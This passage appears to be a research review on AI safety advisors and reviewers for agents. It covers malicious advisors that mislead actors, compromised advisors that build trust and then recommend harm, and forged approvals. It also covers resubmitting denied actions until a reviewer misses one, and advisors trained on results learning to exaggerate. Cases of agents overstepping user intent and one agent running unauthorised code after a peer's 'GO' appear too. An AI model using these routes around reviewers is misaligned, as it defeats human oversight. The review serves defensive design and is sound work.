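Another rule is too strong. Under this rule, the actor passing its own test "is not evidence the advice is wrong", because the test must be checking something else. That is right when the advisor warns about case numbers and the actor has searched only for names, but if the warning is about names, a search that finds none is evidence against it.

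Anthropic's figures measure how often actors consult the advisor and how well they perform, but not how often they follow the advice or whether they recognise bad advice. The performance gains show that actors use some of the advice, but not that the suggested rules produce the right balance.

### Advisors trained on the actor's results

Anthropic's advisors are general-purpose models. *How to Train Your Advisor* instead trains a small advisor specifically to improve an actor's results. The advisor writes its advice, the actor attempts the task, and the advisor earns a reward based only on how well the actor did. The actor stays the same throughout.

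On a set of tax calculations, GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% right alone, 52.0% with an untrained advisor, and 76.8% with a trained one. The drop with the untrained advisor means that poor advice misled it on questions it could otherwise answer. The trained advisor also raised GPT-5.2's score from 67.2% to 85.6% without further training. The test used only 25 tax profiles, so these percentages are rough.

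Training an advisor can also make its advice less harmful. In a second task, Gemini 2.5 Flash received advice on how to fix software in fewer steps. Advice from an untrained advisor cut the average from 19.1 steps to 13.7, but it also lowered the share of problems solved from 61.2% to 52.6%. With advice from the trained advisor, Gemini averaged 14.4 steps and again solved 61.2% of the problems.

In other tests, the actor had to suit the hidden preferences of particular people, such as how long they liked reviews to be. The trained advisor did better than a prompt that listed everyone's real preferences, even though it had no more information than the list contained. It had learned which fact to mention for each request and how to phrase it so that the actor would comply. Its advice on review length worked less well on GPT-5, which the researchers attribute to training that had fitted the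 wording to GPT-4o mini.

Rewarding the final result has a drawback, which is that a failed task doesn't reveal which piece of advice was at fault. *AdviSD* adds a way to find out. After an imperfect run, another model proposes corrections to particular pieces of advice. The method then learns mainly from those where the original advice seems to have affected the actor. For a recorded response of *n* tokens, it estimates the effect as

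influence = [log P(response given the advice) − log P(response without it)] / n

The advisor's own model supplies both probabilities, so the score predicts the advice's influence on the actor rather than measuring it. The researchers also score advice taken from unrelated tasks and use those scores to set the threshold, so that they don't count an effect any advice would have had. When the advisor chooses to give no advice, the method keeps proposed corrections to that choice without scoring them.

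AdviSD raised scores on BFCL-v3, a tool-use benchmark, by 4.2 to 6.4 points compared with training on rewards alone. Across two benchmarks, choosing corrections by influence led to scores 2.5 to 4.9 points higher than choosing the same number at random.

The method scores advice by how much it influenced the actor, regardless of direction, so advice that led the actor into a mistake can score as highly as advice that prevented one. This suits the method's purpose, because harmful advice is worth correcting too. But the score would be a poor measure of an advisor's quality, since a false warning can be very influential.

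### When the reward favours persuasion

An advisor that earns its reward through the actor's results gains nothing directly from being accurate. Suppose a safety advisor has strong evidence against a draft report, which gives a 64% chance that publishing would do harm, and harm is ten times as bad as losing the benefit. If the actor stops with probability *s*, the expected loss is

(1 − s) × 0.64 × 10 + s × 0.36

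Suppose the actor stops 60% of the time when the advisor states the true risk, and 95% of the time when it claims to be certain. The expected loss is then 2.78 with the honest warning and 0.66 with the exaggerated one, so training the advisor on results would teach it to exaggerate.

In this case the exaggeration does some good, because the actor should have stopped anyway. The reward also discourages false alarms, as long as it counts lost work. For a draft with a 5% risk, always stopping loses 0.95 on average and always publishing loses 0.5, so the advisor would learn not to warn. If the reward counted only the harm prevented, the advisor would do best by giving warnings strong enough to stop the actor from publishing any draft.

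But an advisor that says "certain" when the risk is 64% is no longer calibrated. A more obedient actor might drop urgent work over a moderate risk, and a person reading the logs would see "certain" when the evidence was mixed. If the test that decides the reward is flawed, the advisor may also learn to persuade the actor to do whatever the test rewards. To discourage the advisor from overstating risks, the developer could add a separate reward for accurate confidence, such as the logarithmic one described earlier.

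So far, this danger is a prediction based on how the reward works, since neither project trained an advisor to give safety warnings. The impact statement in *How to Train Your Advisor* doesn't name a specific risk. However, the advisor that outperformed a full list of preferences shows that this kind of training can teach a model to present information for the effect it will have.

In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, Koyluoglu (2026) trains an advisor without rewarding it for influence. A teacher model that can see the correct answers studies the actor's attempts under several strategies and writes the advice that would have helped. The advisor then learns to imitate that advice, choosing its strategy and corrections from fixed lists. If no strategy beat the actor's usual approach on an example, the advisor learns not to change the strategy. On a simulated shopping task, the advice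 raised the share of successful purchases from 3.8% to 23.2%.

A safety advisor built this way might choose from a list of findings such as "contains case numbers" or "recipient outside the company". It would have little room for emphasis or emotional language, and the actor could check each finding against the draft. But the teacher still selects advice by whether it improved the actor's score, and the advisor could still choose a false finding from the list. The developer would have to check the advisor's warnings against the drafts, separately from whether they made the actor stop.

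## When do agents trust an advisor too much?

An advisor may be mistaken or under an attacker's control. An actor that trusts it too much then does harm it would have avoided alone. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026) measured this by giving actors an advisor that was secretly trying to make them fail.

### An advisor with a hidden aim

They tested Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6-terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8 on three small sets of tasks.

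- In four tasks, the actor followed links between websites to find a safe download of a video game demo without installing a virus.
- In ten, it picked the best of several online deals while watching for scams.
- In ten, it chose which of several proposed code changes to add to a project, some of which were insecure.

Each actor model worked under three conditions: alone, with a helpful advisor, and with a malicious advisor. The advisor was another language model that had information about which option to promote or discredit, and it gave a sentence or two of reasons. The actor's instructions described the recommendation only as "what another player thinks you should do", so the actor had no information about the advisor's reliability.

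Some of the malicious advice looked like a safety warning. In one task, the actor compared several versions of a function that sends users to a new page after they log in. The safe version rejected any address outside the site. The malicious advisor called this check "a paper shield" and falsely warned that attackers could get around it with unusual characters.

Malicious advice cut the average success rate by 40.6 percentage points, from 71.2% to 30.6%, while good advice raised it by 19.9 points, to 91.1%. The drop was larger because the models had more successes to lose than failures to correct. Malicious advice removed 57% of their successes and good advice removed 69% of their failures, so they weren't more receptive to bad advice. When choosing deals, they succeeded 21.7% of the time with malicious advice, slightly less often than if they had picked one of four deals at random.

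Claude Opus 4.8 rarely changed an answer when Tang and Lin's second assistant disagreed with it. Here, malicious advice lowered its success rate from 70% to 60% on code changes and from 75% to 0% on website tasks. There were four website tasks, so each counts for 25 percentage points and the results for individual models are rough. Still, a model that resists one kind of bad advice may be vulnerable to another.

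The models could often tell good suggestions from bad ones, which is better evidence that they gave the advice too much weight than these losses are. The losses alone don't show this, because an actor that knows nothing about its advisor might reasonably assume that most advisors are honest. If more than about 67% were honest, an actor that behaved like these models would succeed more often with an advisor than without one.

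### Judging advice only when asked

Robinson and colleagues separately asked the same models to rate the recommended actions from −1 (leads to failure) to +1 (leads to success). On average, the models rated the malicious advisor's suggestions −0.47 and the helpful advisor's +0.54. All six models rated the helpful suggestions higher. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models could judge the advice but trusted it without judging it.

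The models may instead have judged the actions but been persuaded by the advisor's arguments. A cautionary prompt told actors that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative and that they should follow it only if they believed it was correct. This recovered 18.1 of the 40.6 points lost to malicious advice. At least part of the loss therefore came from actors not checking the advice, but persuasion could account for some of the rest. Pradhan and Goley found a similar gap between how models reviewed a claim by itself and how they handled it in a discussion.

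Agents can be much harder to mislead when the manipulation is obvious. In *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), a simulation set in New York City, some agents tried to steer others towards billboards. The others resisted more than 90% of direct malicious suggestions, but were more vulnerable to manipulation that came up in plausible conversations and took effect later. The advisors in Robinson and colleagues' experiment gave plausible reasons too, which may be why they succeeded so often. Later generations of agents in the simulation also made better use of helpful suggestions and rejected fewer of them, so agents can become more discerning without becoming more suspicious of everyone.

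OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on another company's systems, then went ahead after a second agent posted "GO", which the first agent took as authorisation.

### Separating the advice from the decision

Robinson and colleagues' remedy is a *vigilance harness*, software that makes three separate calls to a model and combines the answers. It works in five steps.

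1. The first call reads the advice and extracts the recommended action, such as "merge change C".
2. The second call rates that action from −1 to +1 without seeing the advice.
3. The third call chooses an action unaided, without seeing the advice or the rating.
4. The harness uses the rating to update its trust in the advisor, a number between 0 and 1.
5. If the advised action differs from the actor's own choice, the harness takes the advised action only if its trust in the advisor exceeds its estimate of the actor's ability.

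For the fourth step, the harness treats the rating as evidence about the advisor's intentions. If current trust is λ and the rating is *v*, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the advisor is helpful as

p = λ(1 + v) / (λ(1 + v) + (1 − λ)(1 − v))

The harness then moves its trust part of the way towards that probability:

new trust = λ + α × |v| × (p − λ)

The step size α controls how quickly trust changes, and |v| gives strong ratings more weight than weak ones. The table shows what happens after one suggestion when trust starts at 0.5, the actor's own ability is 0.7 and α is 0.5.

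| Rating of the advised action | Probability that the advisor is helpful | New trust | Action taken if the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.20 | 0.41 | The actor's own |
| +0.8 | 0.90 | 0.66 | The actor's own |
| +1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | The advisor's |

A new advisor can change the actor's decision only if the actor rates the suggestion above about +0.89. But trust builds over repeated suggestions. After a second suggestion rated +0.8, trust reaches 0.77, which is enough for the advisor to override the actor.

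The estimate of the actor's ability strongly affects the results. Robinson and colleagues normally based it on each model's success rate when working alone, but they also tried fixed values. At 0.2, a new advisor's first suggestion always overrides the actor, because even the worst possible rating only lowers the starting trust from 0.5 to 0.25. Success with malicious advice fell to 1.4%, compared with 30.6% without the harness. At 0.8, the first suggestion can never override the actor, because trust can't rise above 0.75 in one step. Success with malicious advice was then 68.1%, but good advice no longer helped.

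### What the protection costs

With the normal setting, the harness recovered 36.4 points of success rate under malicious advice but lost 17.2 points under good advice. The cautionary prompt lost almost as many points under good advice (15.6) and recovered only half as many under malicious advice. The table gives success rates with and without the harness.

| Task | No advisor | Malicious advice | Malicious advice, harness | Good advice | Good advice, harness |
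|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 79.2% | 29.2% | 70.8% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| Deals | 67.8% | 21.7% | 66.7% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Code changes | 66.7% | 40.8% | 63.3% | 98.3% | 83.3% |
| **Average** | **71.2%** | **30.6%** | **66.9%** | **91.1%** | **73.9%** |

Much of the harness's protection comes from the actor ignoring the advisor. On average, an actor with the harness performed about as well as an actor with no advisor, whichever kind of advice it received. The exception was code changes, where the actor with the harness still got about half the benefit of good advice.

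The models' ratings of good suggestions probably explain this difference. They averaged +0.92 for code changes, +0.65 for deals and +0.05 for websites. If trust starts at 0.5 for each choice, a rating of +0.92 raises it to about 0.71, just above the models' average ability on code changes. A rating of +0.65 raises it only to about 0.60, which isn't enough to override the actor's choice of deal, and a rating of +0.05 hardly changes it.

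Whether the harness is worth using depends on what share of advisors are honest. For code changes, the actor succeeds more often with the harness than with no advisor or with an advisor it trusts without protection when between about 17% and 60% of advisors are honest. For deals, the range is about 22% to 69%. Above those ranges, the actor does better without the harness if all failures are equally bad. But if following a malicious advisor could install a virus, while ignoring an honest one would only waste time, the harness would be worth using even when most advisors are honest. For websites, the actor succeeded less often with the harness than with no advisor, whether the advice was honest or malicious, but four tasks are too few to establish that the harness does harm.

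The harness also used more tokens on average than the cautionary prompt, but it records the rating of each suggestion, so a person can see why the actor followed or ignored it.

Robinson and colleagues also tested the method on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Malicious advice lowered success by 20.0 points on average, and good advice raised it by 18.3. The models rated malicious moves less accurately than in the other tasks, and the researchers attribute the harness protecting them less well than the cautionary prompt to these poorer ratings. The harness's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the actor can judge a suggestion by itself.

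### When a trusted advisor turns

The formula gives the harness another weakness. The actor's rating of a suggestion affects the decision only by changing trust in the advisor. An advisor with a good record can therefore get the actor to take an action that the actor has rated as harmful.

Suppose an advisor makes four suggestions that the actor rates at +0.8. With the same settings as before, trust rises from 0.5 to 0.90. An attacker then takes control of the advisor and recommends an action that the actor rates at −0.6. Trust falls to 0.84, still above the actor's ability of 0.7, so the harness takes the harmful action. A rule against taking any action with a negative rating would prevent this, but the published method doesn't include one.

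Zhou and colleagues had models summarise each peer's record in a separate step, which worked well against consistently deceptive peers. In one test, three of four peers gave answers with small deliberate errors and the fourth was always right. Gemini 3 Flash answered 84.4% of general knowledge questions correctly when it saw only the peers' current answers, and 97.8% when it first used their records to identify the most reliable peer. That test had only 90 questions, but most of the other models improved too.

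But the same step made models more vulnerable when a reliable peer suddenly failed. Zhou and colleagues warn that a trusted peer may later be compromised. A peer's good record can make a later attack more effective, whether the model summarises the record in words or the harness reduces it to a number.

### Does the remedy suit a safety advisor?

The harness works best when the advisor is wrong and the actor can recognise bad advice. But a safety advisor is most useful when the actor has overlooked a danger. The harness can't distinguish these cases, because in both the advisor recommends something the actor rates poorly.

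Suppose the actor plans to publish a report that contains patients' case numbers, which it doesn't regard as identifiers, and the advisor correctly tells it to hold the report back. The second call then has to rate holding the report back. In the website tasks, Robinson and colleagues' instructions defined value by safe progress towards the goal, so a wasted step counted as badly as a virus. On a scale like that, holding the report back would look like failure. A developer could give harm more weight on the scale, but the second call would still have to identify the danger without the advisor's explanation that the case numbers match a patient registry.

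If the actor rates holding the report back at −0.6, trust falls to 0.41 and the actor publishes. After two more correct warnings about similar reports, trust is 0.27. Even if the actor rated a fourth warning at +1, trust would rise only to 0.63, and the actor would still publish.

Now suppose a different advisor misses the case numbers and gives all three reports an all-clear. The actor already wanted to publish, so it might rate this advice at +0.8 each time. All-clears can reassure an actor that should have checked further, and here they also raise its trust in the advisor to 0.85. This advisor can then override the actor, even though it missed every danger and the advisor that caught them all can't. This is a severe case of the problem with letting an actor decide how much weight to give advice, since the blind spot that causes its mistake also makes it distrust the correction.

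*Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) distinguishes two ways to judge a source. An outcome-based strategy compares the source's past reports with what turned out to be true, as developers do when they evaluate a pregnancy test. An expectation-based strategy lowers trust in a source when its report seems unlikely. The harness uses a version of the second strategy, because it never learns whether its ratings were right.

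In Hahn and colleagues' simulations, agents that judged sources by their expectations were about as accurate as agents that gave every source the same moderate trust. But the expectation-based agents could split into groups that were almost certain of opposite conclusions, even when they didn't communicate with one another. The agents with fixed trust split this way only when they communicated. If actors judge a safety advisor by their expectations, two copies of the same actor could come to opposite views of it because they happened to see different cases first.

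The simulated agents also had an advantage over the harness. When one of them heard an unlikely claim, it trusted the source less but also became slightly more inclined to believe the claim. In the harness, a warning can reduce trust in the advisor, but it can't change the actor's rating of the action, because the call that produces the rating doesn't include the warning.

Small errors in the actor's judgement can distort its trust much more than one might expect. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, model agents that never learn the truth and instead compare each source with their own reasoning, which they assume is unbiased. They define accuracy as correlation with the truth. If an agent knows how accurate its own reasoning is, and its errors are unrelated to the source's, it can estimate the source's accuracy as

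correlation between the source and own reasoning / accuracy of own reasoning

Suppose an actor's reasoning has an accuracy of 0.2. An advisor with an accuracy of 0.9, whose errors are unrelated to the actor's, has a correlation of 0.18 with the actor's reasoning. The actor divides 0.18 by 0.2 and correctly estimates the advisor's accuracy at 0.9. A second advisor has an accuracy of 0.5 but shares one of the actor's blind spots, which raises their correlation from 0.10 to 0.20. The actor therefore estimates this advisor's accuracy at 1.0 and prefers it to the more accurate first advisor.

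If the actor's own accuracy were 0.8, the same shared blind spot would do much less damage. The actor would estimate the two advisors' accuracies at 0.90 and 0.63, and would choose the right one. An actor with poor judgement therefore has more need of a good advisor but is less able to recognise one. Gentzkow and colleagues also find that biased agents can become overconfident in their own reasoning, which would make an actor even less likely to accept a correction.

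Jaquiery and Yeung point out that people trust an advisor too much if it tailors its advice to what they already believe. An attacker who compromised the advisor could exploit this by having it approve whatever the actor plans to do on routine tasks and then use the trust it has gained to recommend something harmful.

Judging the advisor by outcomes avoids much of this, but outcomes are hard to observe for safety warnings. If the actor heeds a warning and holds the report back, no harm occurs whether the warning was right or wrong, so someone other than the actor still has to check the report to find out which.

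## How can advisory oversight be made hard to ignore and hard to exploit?

An actor with a safety advisor may control when it asks for advice, what the advisor sees, how often it asks again and what it does with the reply. Each gives it a chance to ignore the advisor or to get an approval it shouldn't have. This can happen even if the actor has no hidden aim. Trębacz and colleagues point out that an agent optimised to finish its task is under pressure to treat a required approval as one more obstacle.

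### When to ask

Actors often don't consult a safety model when they have the choice, so a developer can require them to consult it before any action they can't undo, such as publishing a report, deleting records or sending money.

The main drawback is delay. In early tests of *LEASH* (2026), a safety system for robots, the general-purpose model GPT-6 Luna took about 20 seconds per check. A task needed ten or more checks, which added over three minutes of waiting. *LEASH* switched to a *decision model*, which answers a fixed question with a score or a choice instead of writing text.

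Developers can also check fewer actions. Anthropic lets its coding agent, Claude Code, read files and edit those inside the user's project without a check, because people can review the edits later through version control. Riskier actions go to a classifier with two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and blocks 8.5% of harmless actions. The second reconsiders the blocked actions more slowly and cuts that rate to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share of actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

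Users tend to weaken checks that interrupt them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and that many of these rules covered almost any command. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules.

Developers must also decide what happens when the advisor doesn't answer. With Anthropic's advisor tool, if a call fails or the actor has used up its calls, the actor receives an error and continues without advice. That is sensible for coding tips, but it would let an actor take an irreversible action without the required consultation. The system should hold such an action until the advisor replies, even though an outage would then stop work.

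When the actor consults the advisor just before acting, it already has a plan to defend. Anthropic therefore suggests instructing the actor to consult the advisor after it has looked at the relevant files but before it writes anything, and again when it judges the work finished. The extra consultation adds time and expense, and early approval could make the actor overconfident, as *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* found with people.

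Approval of a plan shouldn't count as approval of every action that follows. Anthropic found a related mistake in most of the classifier misses it examined, where the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as permission. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

### What the advisor sees

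An actor that writes its own summary for the advisor can leave out whatever might cause a warning. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a similar problem, in which a well-informed sender reports to a receiver whose decision affects them both, but the two want somewhat different things. If each anticipates how the other will behave, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a sender who shares the receiver's aims can reveal everything, while messages from a sender with exactly opposite aims carry no useful information.

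Suppose a draft's risk ranges from 0 to 1, and the advisor wants the strictness of its conditions to match the risk, but the actor always wants them 0.1 less strict. If the advisor believed the actor's reports, the actor would report a risk of 0.6 as 0.5. If the advisor expected this and added 0.1 to every report, the actor would report 0.4 instead. As both kept adjusting, exact figures would soon give the advisor no information about the risk.

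A rougher report can still be credible. If all levels of risk are equally likely and both sides lose more the further the conditions are from what they want, the actor can truthfully say whether the risk is above or below 0.7. The advisor then sets the strictness at 0.85 or 0.35. At a risk of exactly 0.7, the actor wants 0.6, which is midway between the two, so it gains nothing by lying. If the actor wanted conditions 0.25 less strict than the advisor does, even this report would not be credible.

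Language models may not reason this way, but training that rewards approval would favour whatever descriptions get approved. To remedy this, the system should assemble what the advisor reads, instead of the agent. Developers differ in how much they include. Anthropic's advisor tool sends the whole conversation. OpenAI's Auto-review sends a shortened version that includes the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. The Claude Code classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions.

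Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the classifier's input so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. The classifier performed worse on cases of overreach when Anthropic included both. A version given only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

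Removing information makes some problems harder for the classifier to catch. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or invented it. The same design could also fail if the agent tries to publish a draft report that someone else wrote, because the classifier would see the request to publish the file but not the case numbers inside it.

The system can fill such gaps by looking up facts itself. Anthropic later gave its classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier before and after these changes with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. For the draft report, the system could look up any case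 numbers in the patient registry and attach the result.

### Asking again after a refusal

Companies sometimes replace an auditor who is likely to criticise their accounts with one who isn't, a practice called *opinion shopping*. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) estimated that it motivated 17% of auditor dismissals by US companies between 1996 and 1998. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* found that when companies received a better opinion after changing the partner in charge of their audit, the new partners were more inclined to approve accounts than the ones they replaced.

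An actor can do something similar by submitting a refused action again. If a reviewer misses a share *m* of harmful requests and judges every attempt independently, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of overreaching actions in synthetic tests, so its *m* is 9.7%. The table also shows the 17% that Anthropic's classifier missed in real cases.

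| Independent attempts | Reviewer misses 9.7% | Reviewer misses 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | 26% | 43% |
| 5 | 40% | 61% |
| 10 | 64% | 84% |
| 20 | 87% | 98% |

In practice, repeated attempts aren't independent, because a reviewer that detects a danger once will probably detect it again. If it always approved the same 9.7% of harmful requests and always denied the others, resubmitting a denied request unchanged would gain nothing. A different reviewer's verdict isn't fully independent either. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judge models that differed only in the random seed used in training.

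The table can also understate the danger, because an actor that reads the reasons for a denial can revise its request. The reviewer should approve a revision that removes the danger. But if a revision answers only the reviewer's objection and leaves the danger in place, each attempt may be more likely to succeed than the last. The true chance after three attempts could therefore be above or below 26%.

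Capping denials limits how much these chances accumulate. OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems both intervene after three denials in a row, which would keep the chance for OpenAI's reviewer to 26% if attempts were independent. Their limits on total denials are looser, and Anthropic's is 20 per session.

The stricter limit should seldom interrupt honest work. If a reviewer denies 0.9% of safe requests and its errors are independent, it would deny three in a row less than once in a million times. In practice this would happen more often, because a reviewer that misunderstands a safe request is likely to misunderstand it again. Handing the decision to a person is useful in those cases too.

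Approval after a denial also deserves more suspicion than approval at the first attempt. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and the reviewer denies 90.3% of those and 0.9% of the safe ones. Only about 0.1% of the requests it approves the first time are harmful. If the actor resubmits denied requests unchanged and the reviewer judges them afresh, the harmful share rises to 9% among requests approved after one denial and 91% among those approved after two. The 9% and 91% figures assume independent verdicts, but even without that assumption, about half of the requests denied the first time are harmful, so the reviewer should know about earlier denials.

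Some requests for a second review are reasonable. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) studied companies that avoided a warning about their survival by moving to another office of the same audit firm. This was more common among companies with a low risk of bankruptcy, and they tended to choose offices that raised few false alarms. The study concludes that the switches weren't opportunistic. A system could therefore allow another review when the actor has changed the action or found new evidence, but not when it resubmits the same request.

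The best evidence for taking the choice of reviewer away from the party under review comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe an experiment with 473 plants that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the legal standard. For a random half of the plants, the researchers

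- assigned the auditors at random
- paid them a flat fee from a central fund
- had an independent agency repeat a random 20% of their measurements
- linked their pay to accuracy from the second year.

These auditors were 80% less likely to report false compliance, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

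A developer can copy most of this. The system can assign the reviewer, and the reviewer's training shouldn't reward it for approving actions. People or a stronger model can recheck a random sample of its verdicts. The rechecks take effort, but they show how often the reviewer is right without relying on the actor's opinion of it.

### What the actor does with the reply

An actor might ask for advice to have an approval on record. In *Taking advice*, experienced judges took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements. Harvey and Fischer suggest that the judges wanted to share responsibility when a mistake would be serious. The judges may also have valued accuracy more when the stakes were higher, so the result doesn't show what their motive was.

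Training could produce the same behaviour without any fear of blame. If developers penalise an actor less for a harmful action when the advisor approved it, the actor can learn to collect approvals instead of checking its work. Developers can avoid this by judging the actor on the outcome, regardless of what the advisor said. The actor then has a reason to follow an accurate advisor and to keep checking its own work. But it will sometimes lose reward for a reasonable decision based on wrong advice.

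The actor also needs a way to verify that a message comes from its advisor. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) treats databases, tools and other outside services as untrusted, because an agent may mistake malicious text in them for instructions. Someone could plant a forged approval from the advisor in the same way. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent took another agent's "GO" as authorisation.

An *authenticated channel* prevents forgery by carrying advice in a part of the conversation that web pages, tools and other agents can't write to. When a user overrides a denial, OpenAI does something similar by inserting a marker with the developer's level of authority. Such a channel takes work to build and verifies only who sent the advice, so if an attacker takes over the advisor, its messages will still pass as authentic.

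People also need to be able to read the advice so they can check whether the actor followed it. In Anthropic's advisor tool, developers receive Claude Opus 4.8's advice as plain text, but they receive Claude Opus 5's advice in encrypted form, which they can't read.

Developers could require the actor to record a reason whenever it overrides a warning, but experience in hospitals suggests that this does little by itself. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. Their most common reason was "Will Monitor as Recommended", which identifies no problem with the alert. A language model can easily write a more convincing reason, so the system should ask for a claim it can check, such as that a colleague removed the case numbers from the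 latest draft.

Making overrides harder can reduce them. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a hospital system that required doctors to phone the laboratory to override alerts against repeating certain tests. They overrode only 3% of these alerts, though the reported savings didn't account for the doctors' time. The effort of a phone call wouldn't deter an AI agent, but having to convince a person would still limit what it could override.

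### When people should review disputes

People can't review everything well. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while an automated classifier blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

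Adding the testers' decisions to the classifier's would have helped little, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

People seem to pay more attention to some kinds of request than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests to take a particular action. Some of those rejections are probably about quality rather than safety. Still, a reviewer may make a better decision from a summary of the dispute, including the plan, the warning and the actor's reason for rejecting the warning, than from a single command.

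A hospital study shows how a second review of overrides can work. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* found that prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 very severe alerts. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides made recommendations in only 3.2% of cases, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations. The study doesn't show how many harmful overrides the pharmacists missed.

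### A gate for severe harm, advice for the rest

Developers can gate the most harmful actions and let the actor decide about the others. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two hospitals whose software used the same service to detect dangerous drug combinations. One hospital blocked the most dangerous orders and displayed other alerts according to severity. The other didn't separate alerts by severity.

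Clinicians complied with all of the most severe alerts at the first hospital, where a block guaranteed compliance, and with 34% at the second. Compliance with moderately severe alerts was also higher at the first hospital (29% versus 10%). Clinicians may take warnings more seriously when they see fewer trivial ones, though the two hospitals could have differed in other ways.

Similarly, Anthropic's classifier should never approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave the automated mode or run the command themselves.

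The first objection to gates is that they stop legitimate work. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* notes that one nearly absolute block on a drug order caused clinically important delays in treatment. Strom, who helped test that block, said in HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* that hospitals should use such blocks only when there is no alternative. His example was prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant patient. The gates that Zhao and colleagues tested also lowered some agents' completion scores and greatly increased token use.

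The second objection is that oversight depends entirely on one fallible model. People may also become less careful when they know a model will check the work. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

A second model may not catch many of the first model's most confident mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which a fast decision model had confidently graded a text wrongly. Language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with the 50% expected if the errors were independent. A slow model that checks a fast one could have the same problem when judging whether an action is safe, though that task differs from grading text.

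An advisor, like a gate, is a fallible model, and it gives no warning when it misses a danger. A gate at least leaves the actor's own checks in place. It also has less power to cause harm because it can only block or allow an action, whereas a malicious advisor can persuade the actor to do something new. This advantage shrinks if the gate also suggests alternatives.

The amount of legitimate work lost depends on how many actions the gate covers and how well the actor responds to warnings. Suppose, as before, that 200 of 10,000 drafts are harmful, and the safety model flags 180 of those and 490 safe ones. A gate blocks every flagged draft. An actor with discretion stops at 70% of the correct warnings and 10% of the false alarms. Losses are measured on a scale where one lost benefit counts as 1.

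| | Harmful drafts published | Safe drafts dropped | Cost if harm is 5 times as bad | Cost if harm is 20 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 20 | 490 | 590 | 890 |
| Advice | 74 | 49 | 419 | 1,529 |

The gate is better when harm is more than about eight times as bad as losing the benefit. If the actor stopped at 90% of correct warnings instead of 70%, the gate would be better only when harm is more than about 25 times as bad. An actor that responds well to warnings can therefore have discretion over more serious actions. The gate would also lose less benefit than the table shows if the actor could repair blocked drafts.

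For actions outside the gate, the advisor should avoid trivial warnings. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately let their code reviewer miss some problems so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy system. In their approach, a comment is worth making when

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

is above zero. The first term grows with the severity of the harm, so the same rule favours more warnings about dangerous actions.

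### A test of whether an actor heeds warnings

To choose between a gate and advice, a developer has to measure how the actor responds to correct warnings and false alarms. A suitable test would have four steps.

1. Let the actor work until it proposes an action, such as publishing a draft, and save that state. Have experts identify equal numbers of harmful and safe drafts. The actor should propose the actions itself, because models judge their own actions more favourably than other people's.
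2. Restart from each saved state three times, with no warning, with an irrelevant warning and with a specific one. An irrelevant warning might say that the workspace is short of storage. The specific warning says that the draft contains identifiers, so it is correct for the harmful drafts and a false alarm for the safe ones.
3. Switch off any gate, and keep the channel, length, tone and stated confidence of the warnings the same. Give the actor the same information about the advisor's past accuracy each time.
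4. Record whether the actor carries out the proposed action unchanged. If it changes the draft, have experts check the new version. Record separately whether it finishes the task.

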